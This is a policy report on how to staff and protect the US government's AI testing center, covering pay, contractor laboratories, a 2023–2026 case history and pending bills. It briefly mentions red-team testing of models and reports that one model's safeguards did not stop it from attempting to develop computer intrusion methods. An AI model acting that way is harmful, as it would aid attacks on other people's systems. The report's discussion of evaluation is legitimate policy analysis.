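Until August 2026, the normal maximum for critical position pay was level II of the Executive Schedule, now $228,000. The eCFR, the government's online compilation of regulations, shows that an agency could pay up to level I, now $253,100, in exceptional circumstances, and needed the president's written approval to go higher. According to ModernAction's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), the new rule makes level I the default maximum and lets OPM's director approve higher pay.

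This should help a technical agency recruit, but the scientist takes on a new risk. According to ModernAction, the rule clarifies that an employee cannot appeal or file a grievance when the agency reduces or ends her critical pay. A researcher whose salary fell from $253,100 to $197,200 would lose 22 percent of her pay. An official who could not justify dismissing her might instead cut her pay so that she could not afford to stay.

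Bonuses are another way to pay more. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from a think tank that supports the administration, describes yearly awards of up to $10,000, or $25,000 with OPM's approval. Agencies can also offer bonuses worth up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent if OPM agrees. But for ordinary General Schedule staff, salary and bonuses together cannot exceed level I of the Executive Schedule, so someone already at the salary ceiling could receive at most about $56,000 more in a year. OPM lets agencies combine critical pay with recruitment and retention bonuses, but employees who receive critical pay do not get locality pay.

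### Hiring quickly and what it costs the employee

Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip much of the usual hiring procedure when it has a severe shortage of candidates. Managers do not have to rank applicants or give preference to veterans. The America First Policy Institute says OPM has authorized the use of this authority for technical AI jobs through 2028, but the institute considers attracting good applicants harder than choosing among them.

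The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the federal AI testing center was then called, used direct hiring for its researchers. A CAISI notice for a research scientist offered an appointment that could "be extended up to four years without further competition," which implies the post was temporary. The recruit might also have to serve a one-year trial period under the 2025 rule that ends employment by default. The notice included the administration's four essay questions but said answers were optional and would not be scored.

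A CAISI recruit could therefore accept a large pay cut without gaining the job security that traditionally makes up for low federal salaries. The tenure theory depends on that security, and a term appointment weakens it because an official can let the term run out without ever trying to dismiss her.

Those openings soon closed. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated in September 2026 after the center changed its name, says that none of the center's six teams is hiring.

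### What contractors can pay

The Bell Report's standard of reasonable pay still governs contractor salaries. Operators set their own pay scales, but the government reimburses only compensation that is reasonable for the work. The Energy Department's contracting officers generally review the operator's yearly plan for raises, but they look mostly at the total and leave individual raises to the laboratory.

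In 2013, Congress added a cap on how much of any one employee's compensation the government will reimburse. The cap, $487,000 a year for contracts awarded since June 2014, rises with labor costs. Agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need. The contractor can pay more from its own funds, but a nonprofit that runs a single laboratory has little money of its own.

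The Energy Department has also used its control over reimbursement to hold down pay across its laboratories. In late 2010 President Obama proposed a two-year freeze on federal pay scales, and Congress enacted it. The law did not cover contractor employees, but Energy Secretary Steven Chu announced a matching freeze for the companies and universities that ran the department's sites. This contradicts the distance theory's prediction that a federal freeze would not affect contractor staff.

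Chu's freeze was meant to save money and covered tens of thousands of people regardless of their research, so it was not politicization. But it shows that the department can restrict the pay of laboratory staff it does not employ. The president's announcement for 2027 does not itself cover laboratory staff, but the Secretary of Energy could decide to follow it, as Berkeley Lab's contract allows.

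### Offers for an AI research engineer

FreshGovJobs' *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026), a copy of a federal job notice, gives the salary for a research engineer at CAISI in February 2026. The job involved attacking AI systems to find weaknesses and writing evaluation software, which AI companies also hire people to do. Two months earlier, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised a similar research job in Washington or San Francisco at $120,579 to $195,200.

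Laboratories and nonprofit FFRDC operators have no common pay scale, so the table shows the most pay the government will normally reimburse. That limit is far above what most of their staff earn. The estimates from the Federation of American Scientists are multiples of the federal pay ceiling, converted here to dollars using the 2026 ceiling.

| Employer and position | Yearly amount | What it measures |
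|---|---|---|
| NIST, band III scientist or engineer | $85,447–$133,142 | Salary |
| CAISI, research engineer | $121,785–$197,200 | Advertised salary |
| Federal agency, critical position | Up to $253,100 without special approval | Basic pay |
| National laboratory or nonprofit FFRDC operator | $487,000, adjusted upward since 2014 | Limit on reimbursement for one person |
| AI company, new PhD | About $394,000, "frequently" | Federation's estimate of total compensation |
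| AI company, median software engineer | Over $500,000 | Figure cited by America First Policy Institute |
| AI company, senior researcher | $986,000 or more | Federation's estimate of total compensation |

The Federation's claim that new PhDs frequently earn twice the federal ceiling is plausible. The America First Policy Institute cites a median of more than $500,000 for software engineers in the industry, over two and a half times the ceiling. That figure comes from Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay. It is indirect evidence about new graduates because it covers people at every career stage.

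The evidence for the senior figure is weaker. The think tank also mentions a reported Meta package worth as much as $1.5 billion, but an offer that extreme is almost no guide to what an ordinary senior researcher earns. Five times the ceiling may well be typical pay at the leading companies but an overestimate for the rest of the industry.

Comparing new PhDs' company pay with the federal ceiling understates the gap, because few of them would start at that ceiling in government. A NIST notice for an AI technical expert accepts a doctorate as the qualification for band III but requires a year of senior experience for band IV. If the Federation is right, a company could pay a new PhD about three times the top band III salary.

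Other differences make the gap look larger than it is. Company pay often includes shares, which can lose value, and employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs when they want to. Federal employees get a pension and, if they have a permanent post, more job security. But these benefits would have to be worth several hundred thousand dollars a year to close the gap for a senior researcher.

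Contractor status would close only part of the pay gap. The Federation of American Scientists says that an FFRDC can recruit competitively from the same pools as industry, and suggests that a full AI laboratory could be about the size of the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University. The institute has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, or $186,000 per employee. That has to cover benefits, buildings and computers as well as pay, so the average salary must be below the federal ceiling. An AI laboratory could pay a few leading researchers much more, but 30 people at $986,000 each would cost nearly $30 million a year. The Federation's smaller pilot version would have a total budget of only a few tens of millions of dollars.

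Researchers care about more than pay. The Federation points out that many leading industry researchers have looked for university jobs at far lower salaries because they want freedom to choose and publish their work. The Bell Report called challenging work the most important condition for a successful laboratory. If both are right, an evaluation center can recruit some excellent people below market pay, but it will quickly lose that advantage if officials interfere with what its staff publish.

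### Outside offers and political pressure

A good outside offer gives a scientist some independence that no statute provides. If she can double her salary by leaving, the threat of dismissal won't frighten her much, and she can more easily resign in public over a suppressed result.

The threatened walkout in the AD-X2 affair mattered because the military needed the Bureau's staff, but an official who wants an AI testing group to stop its work would welcome its researchers' resignations. A resignation can still embarrass him, but it also removes the person most likely to object to the next decision, and he may be able to choose her successor.

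High turnover would also weaken the group even when nobody interferes with it. If 10 percent of the staff leave each year, about 66 percent of the original group remain after four years. If better offers from other employers raise the yearly rate to 25 percent, only about 32 percent remain, and most of the people who remember how earlier tests worked have gone.

Higher pay would reduce this turnover, but its effect on independence depends on who can take the money away. A protected federal salary of $250,000 would encourage a scientist to stay and give her some security if she spoke out. If she instead received critical pay that the agency could withdraw without appeal, she would still have a reason to stay, but also another reason to keep quiet. At a contractor-operated laboratory, the employer controls her raise, which helps her if the employer is willing to defend her work to its sponsor.

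### Shares in AI companies

Many experienced AI researchers own shares or options in the companies whose systems a government center would test. It is a crime for a federal employee to take part in an official matter that would directly and predictably affect her financial interests, unless an exemption or waiver applies. Small holdings in publicly traded companies are exempt, but a researcher who has spent several years at a leading laboratory may own far more.

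She can sell the shares or stay out of work that affects the company. Selling may be difficult if the company is private, and staying out would leave her with little to do at a center that tests only a few developers. The America First Policy Institute lists the loss of equity among the reasons experts hesitate to join the government. The CAISI research scientist would have had to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year afterward.

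The criminal rule covers government employees but generally not a contractor's staff, so a contractor-operated laboratory could hire some people whom NIST could not easily use. But the purchasing rules require an FFRDC to avoid organizational conflicts of interest, and a sponsor could also restrict personal shareholdings in the contract. It would have good reason to, because an evaluator whose savings depend on a company's share price has a motive to go easy on the company's model, whoever employs her. A politician who dislikes her results could also use her shares to discredit them.

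## A case report: the United States AI testing center, 2023 to 2026

Having worked for an AI company can cause a government researcher as much trouble as owning shares in one. In April 2026 the new director of the federal AI testing center lost the job within days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the center tests. The center is a civil service unit at NIST. In three years it has gone through a change of president, a wave of firings, two changes of name and an order to stop publishing, so its history can show how each protection worked in practice.

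### An institute without a statute

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, to develop guidelines for safe AI and evaluate new models. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director a few months later. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the institute under Kelly reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release.

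Those agreements were voluntary, and no statute defined the institute's duties. Its leaders also owed their jobs to politicians. Biden's secretary of commerce, Gina Raimondo, said in a Commerce Department statement that she had "selected these individuals" for the leadership team. This caused no obvious trouble while the president supported the work.

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. Meyer (2025) points out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute survived this. But it had nobody permanent to speak for it, because NIST's director had left at the start of the year and Kelly left in early February.

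### The firings of early 2025

Most of the institute's staff were still on probation that February, so they had few rights of appeal. On February 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently, which would gut the institute. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) said that up to about 500 people could be fired, though officials had not settled the number, and that some had already received verbal notice.

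Axios could not tell whether the administration had singled out the institute because of its subject or was simply firing the people who were easiest to fire. Vice President Vance had just told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety," and the institute's staff had not been invited. But the administration was also firing probationary employees across the government.

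On March 3, NIST fired 73 probationary employees, far fewer than the reports had suggested. Forty-two of them worked in the offices that distribute semiconductor subsidies, and Axios (2025) found that none of the 73 were technical staff. A federal court in California had recently ruled that OPM had no authority to order such firings at several other agencies. One fired employee told reporters that NIST "apparently doesn't believe the court order applies to it," according to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025).

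The testers therefore kept their jobs without any legal right to them. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributes this to pushback from Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's own expertise. It also reports that the institute had an unannounced agreement with xAI, the AI company owned by Elon Musk, who was leading the cuts. Some former officials took the agreement as a good sign for the institute. As in the AD-X2 affair, outsiders who valued the work seem to have protected the staff better than any employment rule did. That protection is unreliable because it lasts only as long as the outsiders stay interested.

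### A new name and a new mandate

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* quotes him as saying "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The center stayed within NIST and kept its voluntary agreements with companies. It would now focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks," such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and look for hidden malicious behavior in foreign systems.

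Lutnick also gave the center the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments." This policy goal can conflict with measurement, because foreign regulators could use a serious flaw that an evaluator finds in an American model to argue for regulation. Otherwise the new mandate looks like an ordinary change of priorities, which civil service rules do not prevent. Nothing suggests that Lutnick dismissed researchers to make the change.

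The center continued its work, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation that found security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The president's AI Action Plan gave the center seventeen tasks. By December the center was recruiting again, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered federal jobs, guest researcher posts and collaborations with nonprofits.

### Two directors in three months

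Collin Burns had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him in April 2026 to lead the center. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the secretary of defense had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

Accounts of what happened next differ on whether Burns had started the job and who decided that he should not have it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him four days into his tenure, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. MeriTalk relays a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized where he had worked. In the Commerce Department's milder account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was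 still being onboarded when the department chose someone else. Mitchell quotes no reason beyond a wish to move in a different direction.

Burns's legal position is much the same in each version. On his fourth day, he would have had no general right to make the government prove its reasons, and before his first day he would have been an applicant. The law's list of forbidden motives does not clearly include dislike of a former employer. Officials could reasonably have worried about a conflict of interest, since a director fresh from Anthropic would have supervised tests of its models and its rivals' models. But the usual remedy is recusal or a sale of shares, and the department did not publicly cite a conflict. If the Post is right, this is the clearest case in the center's history of political pressure on an individual.

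Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety in July 2026. His background at an AI company evidently did not prevent him from keeping the post through the change of administration. His case is weak evidence for the tenure theory because no one is known to have tried to remove him.

The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned on July 20, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. But in April the department had announced him as "the next Director" and gave no time limit in the statement Mitchell quotes. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick about reports that the White House had ousted both men. His letter also says that Fall resigned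 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), and the press accounts do not establish that anyone forced him out.

The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the center still had no permanent director. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was filling in, so a political appointee was running the center directly.

### The order to stop publishing

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It called for a voluntary system in which companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber abilities, as quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers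 and researchers.

A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including White House national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account. Officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center would go on testing models internally. Some officials thought the order gave another group work that the center was already doing.

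Security is a plausible reason to withhold some results, since a detailed report on how an unreleased model breaks into computers might help criminals. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, accepted that the National Security Agency should have a large role, but wrote to the White House asking it to let the center publish "to the extent possible." He addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and only copied Lutnick, which suggests he thought the White House would decide.

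The center continued to publish some work after the order, although ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says it "has stopped publishing its research." The center's news page at NIST lists assessments published after the order of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and a joint assessment with the UK's AI Security Institute. It also lists advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task, which is open for comment until February 2027.

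All the models named on that page since the 2025 name change are Chinese. This fits a security explanation fairly well, because anyone can already download those models, while American companies show the center unreleased ones in confidence. It also fits a political explanation, since the administration loses nothing when the government reports a Chinese model's flaws. The joint assessment, which Khanna identifies in his letter as covering Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, even dealt with cyber abilities, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop ways to break into computers.

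Another omission is harder to explain by security, because a test of how a chatbot answers questions about Chinese politics would not help anyone break into a computer. The AI Action Plan asked the center to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna cited a report that the center had dropped this subject from its latest published evaluations.

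The pause caused a visible problem within weeks. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their offensive cyber abilities, then lifted them about two weeks later. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), Anthropic said at the time that the center's researchers had tested its safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong." The public was getting a government test result from the company being tested. The researchers may have fully agreed with Anthropic's statement, but without their report no outsider could check whether they had added reservations.

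Civil service law gave the testers little help. A scientist who believed that officials were hiding a danger to the public might have had a whistleblower claim, but an agency generally decides what it publishes. The reports of the halt do not mention any dismissals, and officials could impose it without dismissing anyone.

### Testing continues

The center expanded its work with companies while its leadership was changing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, dated May 5, 2026, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards so that testers could see what a model could do without restrictions. The earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in updated form, according to Axios'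 *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

Later that month, Transformer reports, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the new agreements and gave no explanation. Testing continued, but its influence was doubtful. According to Transformer's account of the export controls, Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline, but rival advisers to the president made the decision among themselves. No law required them to listen to the center. A body can keep its staff, its access to models and its technical standards and still have little effect on the decisions it was set up to inform.

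### Moving closer to the White House

The center's second name change was mostly cosmetic. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that in September 2026 the president ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." By September 30 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 list of duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI."

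Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October 12 report by the news site The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns lost the directorship.

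The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on November 8. Two former government officials told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts could describe one plan at different stages. Both stories rely on unnamed sources. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

Critics told the AP that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope had been for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts." Others argued that closeness to the president could raise the center's profile and perhaps bring it more money. They have a point, since the center's main weakness during the export dispute was that decision-makers could ignore it.

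Both could turn out to be right, because officials have more reason to control the results of a center they listen to more closely. So far there is more evidence for the critics. Cairncross had helped stop the center's reports in June, four months before the news that its senior officials would report to him. The promised benefits had not appeared by early November, when the center still had no permanent director and the same small appropriation, although a month is too short to judge.

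### Money and staff

The center receives about $10 million a year from Congress. In 2026 it had about $15 million to spend, because it could also use half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP, a think tank, called this too little for the tasks in the AI Action Plan. The AP put the center's yearly allocation at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and Transformer reported in July that the British institute had more than three times as many staff.

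Exact headcounts are hard to find, but the center's $15 million budget sets a rough limit. It would pay for around 80 people at the Software Engineering Institute's cost of about $186,000 per employee, and fewer once the center had bought the computing power its tests require. At the end of September, when hiring had stopped, NIST still described the center as reporting directly to its director.

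The British institute is also part of a government, so its larger budget and staff do not come from a contractor arrangement. Transformer notes that the safety documents for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. The American testers may have found some that nobody disclosed, but the gap in resources is a simpler explanation.

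It is uncertain whether anyone at the center is in Schedule Policy/Career. The four NIST entries on the June 2026 list do not cover the center's testers but might cover its policy staff.

Members of both parties want to make the center more secure. A House bill would write its role into law and authorize $20 million. According to FedScoop, the bill's main sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but it would protect the center's findings only if it also specified who decides what to publish.

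### Persons, programs and findings

The table sorts the main events by what officials were acting on. The last column is a judgment about what would have happened if a university or nonprofit had employed the staff under a contract like Berkeley Lab's.

| Event | Target | Protection that applied | Result | Would contractor employment have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of mass firings, February 2025 | Persons, in bulk | Almost none during probation | Testers kept their jobs | Yes, probably |
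| New mandate, June 2025 | Program | None | Testing continued with new priorities | No |
| Burns's removal, April 2026 | Person | None for a new hire or applicant | He lost the post | Probably not |
| Fall's resignation, July 2026 | Person, if officials forced it | Unknown | He left after three months | Probably not |
| Pause in public reports, June 2026 | Finding | At most, whistleblower law | Some reports stopped; those on Chinese models continued | In part, depending on the contract |
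| Reporting to the White House, late 2026 | Program and finding | None | Unresolved | In form, but perhaps not in effect |

Civil service protections did not decide any of these events. In 2025 most of the staff did not yet have them, and in 2026 officials' actions affected the director, the reports and the chain of command, which the protections do not cover. The protections may have prevented other things, such as the quiet dismissal of a tester whose results displeased someone, but there would be no record of that.

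The judgments about contractors are inferences from a single case, and nobody can test what would have happened with a university in NIST's place. The center's subject also became far more important during these years, so any body that tested these models would probably have drawn some of the same attention from the White House, whoever employed its staff.

The firings are the easiest to judge, because they would not have applied to a contractor's recruits, just as they did not apply to contractors' recruits at the nuclear weapons laboratories. No testers lost their jobs in the March firings, so employment by a contractor would not have saved any jobs then, but it would have spared the testers some anxious weeks and perhaps prevented a few resignations.

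Burns would probably have fared no better under a contractor. A university that hoped to keep its contract would have hesitated to appoint someone from a company the administration was fighting. Federal officials might have objected by phone before the appointment, and the public would never have known. But a contractor could have kept Burns on as a researcher.

For the published reports, the wording of the contract matters more than who the employer is. A publication right like Berkeley's would have given the university grounds to object to a general pause, and it might have kept the results on Chinese propaganda in print. It would not have covered classified findings or information companies had supplied in confidence. The June order put the government's cyber benchmarks into a classified process, so the results that worried officials most would have stayed secret under either arrangement.

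The president could not simply have moved a university's employees into the White House, but he could have had Kratsios and Cairncross take over direction of the work from the agency that sponsors the contract. The laboratory's managers would then have had to satisfy the two men. A contractor could have kept recruiting during the hiring freeze, but on $10 million a year it could not have added many people.

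## Staffing a government AI evaluation body: the options compared

If Congress gave the federal AI testing center a much larger budget, the Commerce Department could staff it in four ways.

The most familiar option is to hire more career civil servants. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a version of this called "CAISI+," which would stay within the department and have its own high-security computing facilities.

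The center could instead rely on term-limited federal hires, who join for a few years under faster procedures and sometimes for higher pay. This suits a field where skills go out of date quickly, but officials can simply let an unwelcome evaluator's term run out.

A contractor-run FFRDC would take the evaluators out of federal employment, and a university or nonprofit would hire them instead.

The last option is a small federal core with evaluators at a laboratory. The core would choose what to test, check the results and make official decisions. Most technical staff would work for a contractor at the laboratory, which would be a new or existing FFRDC.

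The FFRDC model would probably become the core model. Federal rules require a sponsor to have enough expertise to judge its FFRDC's work, and the Federation of American Scientists expects the testing center to supply that expertise. Commerce would no longer meet the requirement if it moved all its AI specialists into the FFRDC.

### Lending staff between institutions

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow an employee from a university, a state government, an FFRDC or an eligible nonprofit for up to two years, and extend the loan for two more. The agency can also lend out its own staff. Private companies cannot take part, so OpenAI could not lend the center an engineer under the act.

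A borrowed researcher can keep her employer's salary and benefits while the agency reimburses some or all of the cost, so a loan can get around federal pay limits. The National Science Foundation has long used such "rotators" to run research programs, and its inspector general complained in 2013 that they cost more than permanent staff. The criminal law on conflicts of interest still applies to borrowed staff, so shares in AI companies would remain a problem.

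An official who disliked a borrowed evaluator's findings could end the loan early, but the evaluator would normally have a job to return to. That makes a loan safer for her than a term appointment, though the center would still lose her.

### What only a federal official may decide

Evaluators at a laboratory can test a model and advise the government about it, but they cannot decide whether a company may release it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026) bars agencies from contracting out inherently governmental functions, which only government officials may perform. Its examples include determining agency policy and approving licensing actions and inspections. Contractors may still carry out inspections, analyze options for officials and help develop regulations.

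The table applies these rules to an evaluation, assuming that the government has the legal power to block a model's release.

| Step | Laboratory staff | Federal officials |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which dangers to study | May recommend | Set the agency's priorities |
| Designing and running the tests | May do all of it | Define the work and accept or reject it |
| Interpreting the results | May estimate the risk | Should be able to check the estimate |
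| Setting the level of risk that justifies action | May analyze the options | Must decide |
| Blocking or restricting the model | May advise | Must decide |
| Hearing the company's appeal | May give expert evidence | Must decide |

Some contract work comes close to being inherently governmental. The Congressional Research Service's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* describes a 2011 White House policy letter that guides agencies in managing such work. Before contracting for a service, an agency must also determine in writing that no part of the service is inherently governmental, and consider how far the contract would restrict officials' discretion. If a laboratory reported that a model was too dangerous to release and nobody at the Commerce Department could follow the analysis, the laboratory would in effect make the decision, even though the secretary would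 sign the order.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation also allows only government officials to supervise federal employees or interview candidates for federal jobs, so the laboratory's best researchers could not help select the people who would check their work.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, draws a similar line, but it relies on private auditors retained by AI companies rather than on government contractors. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the government would license the auditors, and each of the largest AI developers would have to use one. An auditor that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce. Only the secretary could suspend the model, at first for up to 45 days and then, after a written finding, for renewable periods of up to 90 days. The secretary would have to justify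 the order at a hearing.

The testing center has no power of its own to block a release, so a contractor could already do nearly all its technical work.

### The National AI Laboratory proposal

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a new federally funded research and development center, the National AI Laboratory, within two years. The laboratory would develop ways to measure AI models, look for security risks and advise on standards and export controls. By the Federation's count, almost two fifths of the recommendations in the president's AI Action Plan involve the department. It argues mainly that federal hiring is too slow and federal pay too low for so much technical work.

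It describes two possible sizes, a pilot and a full laboratory. The pilot would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost about as much as the cybersecurity FFRDC that Commerce already sponsors. If the full laboratory's budget matched the Software Engineering Institute's, it would be 13 times the testing center's appropriation.

The Federation expects computing to add millions of dollars a year to the cost. Building a leading model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions, but evaluators can test models that companies have already trained.

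The Federation estimates that an FFRDC typically takes 12 to 18 months to go from notice to full operation. Commerce gave its first notice of the cybersecurity center in April 2013 and awarded the contract to MITRE, a nonprofit, 17 months later. If Commerce gave notice of the laboratory in January 2027, the Federation's estimate would make it fully operational between January and July 2028, and AI models could change a great deal in the meantime. The sponsor must show that existing organizations cannot meet the need, publish at least three notices over 90 days and submit its plan to the White House budget office for review, so an administration that did not want an independent evaluator could stop the project before it began.

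An existing laboratory could start sooner because it already has staff, buildings and an operator. The Federation considered several and found that none fits. The Software Engineering Institute works mainly for the Defense Department, while Los Alamos and Berkeley use AI mostly to speed up scientific discovery. This is a good reason to want a dedicated laboratory eventually, but Commerce could still pay an existing one to run particular tests until then.

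### Bills in Congress

Several bills would change who evaluates AI for the government or how the government hires evaluators.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would put the center into law as part of NIST. The secretary of commerce would appoint its director, who would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. These channels might have helped during the dispute over Anthropic's export controls, when the president's advisers were free to ignore the center.

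The bill would let the secretary hire up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the normal appointment and pay rules, and pay them as much as the vice president. It does not mention dismissal, so their job security would depend on the type of appointment they received. The limit of 15 is badly drafted because it also applies to the center's ordinary staff, who are hired under the same subsection. PolicyRisk's *HR9363* treats it as a limit on technical experts only, which is almost certainly what the drafters meant.

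The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to remove the limit on experts but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number.

A more generous earlier discussion draft would have authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let the center pay critical experts above the General Schedule, according to Rep. Lori Trahan, who worked on it with Obernolte. The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, gives its main duties to a new under secretary of commerce instead. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the act provides no appropriation or special hiring power for this office, and that the secretary would choose the under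 secretary without Senate confirmation. The post also notes that Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, had recently left.

Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) says the bill would authorize the center and create testing facilities with the national laboratories, which would move federal policy toward the core model. Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) adds that NIST could use its special authority to hire technical experts through 2035. According to BillTrack50, the bill also requires audits to ensure that temporary fellows do not perform inherently governmental functions. That would limit how much the center could rely on borrowed staff.

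The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put AI evaluation in the Energy Department. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to submit to a federal testing program before deployment or pay at least $1 million a day. They would not have to pass the tests, so no official would have to certify a model as safe. The bill does not specify who would do the testing, but much of the work would probably go to contractors, who run all but one of the department's laboratories.

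### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a civil service can staff a much larger testing body. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its regular staff are civil servants. British law requires the civil service to recruit on merit through open competition, so ministers do not normally choose the researchers.

The institute adds a technical allowance to normal civil service pay. In 2025 it advertised salaries of about £145,000 for the most senior researchers, more than half of it from the allowance. That was slightly less than the American federal pay ceiling at the exchange rate of the time. Salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco, so the offer was probably more competitive in London than the same amount would be in San Francisco. Even so, the British advantage seems to come more from a larger budget and the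 freedom to keep hiring than from high pay.

The institute has no statute of its own either. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its researchers kept their jobs but had no veto over the new priorities.

### How each model responds to pressure

| Pressure | Career civil servants | Term-limited hires | Contractor-run FFRDC | Federal core with laboratory evaluators |
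|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclassification | Possible if the president decides a job influences policy | Rarely needed, since terms expire | Does not apply | Threatens the core only |
| Hiring freeze | Departures go unfilled | Departures and expired terms go unfilled | Contractor can usually keep hiring | Core shrinks; laboratory can keep hiring |
| Layoffs | Slow, under federal rules | Officials can let terms run out | Fast once the money stops | Slow in the core, fast at the laboratory |
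| Pay competition | Weak | Better for a few experts | Better, within reimbursement limits | Better for evaluators than for those who check them |
| Loyalty demands | Mostly at hiring and promotion | At hiring, and possibly at each extension | Indirect, through the sponsor | Direct on the core, indirect on the laboratory |
| Order not to publish | Staff must generally obey | Staff must generally obey | Contract may protect publication | Depends on which body issues the report |

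Term-limited hiring is the weakest model against political pressure, although it may be the quickest way to bring in a few specialists.

Under the federal core model, if the laboratory sends its findings to the core and the core writes the public report, the evaluators' contractual right to publish may be of little use against an order not to publish. The contract should therefore let the laboratory publish under its own name.

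### A body of 100 people

An all-federal evaluation body of 100 people might have 70 career employees and 30 term-limited hires, including the 15 specially paid experts in the House bill. A mixed body of the same size might have a federal core of 20 and 80 evaluators at a laboratory. Three of the core would be leaders, five would define the work and administer the contract, four would handle security and work with other agencies, and eight would have the technical skill to check results.

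We assume that 15 percent of each group leaves in a normal year and that 20 percent of federal staff are on probation. The table treats each event separately.

| Event | All-federal body | Mixed body |
|---|---|---|
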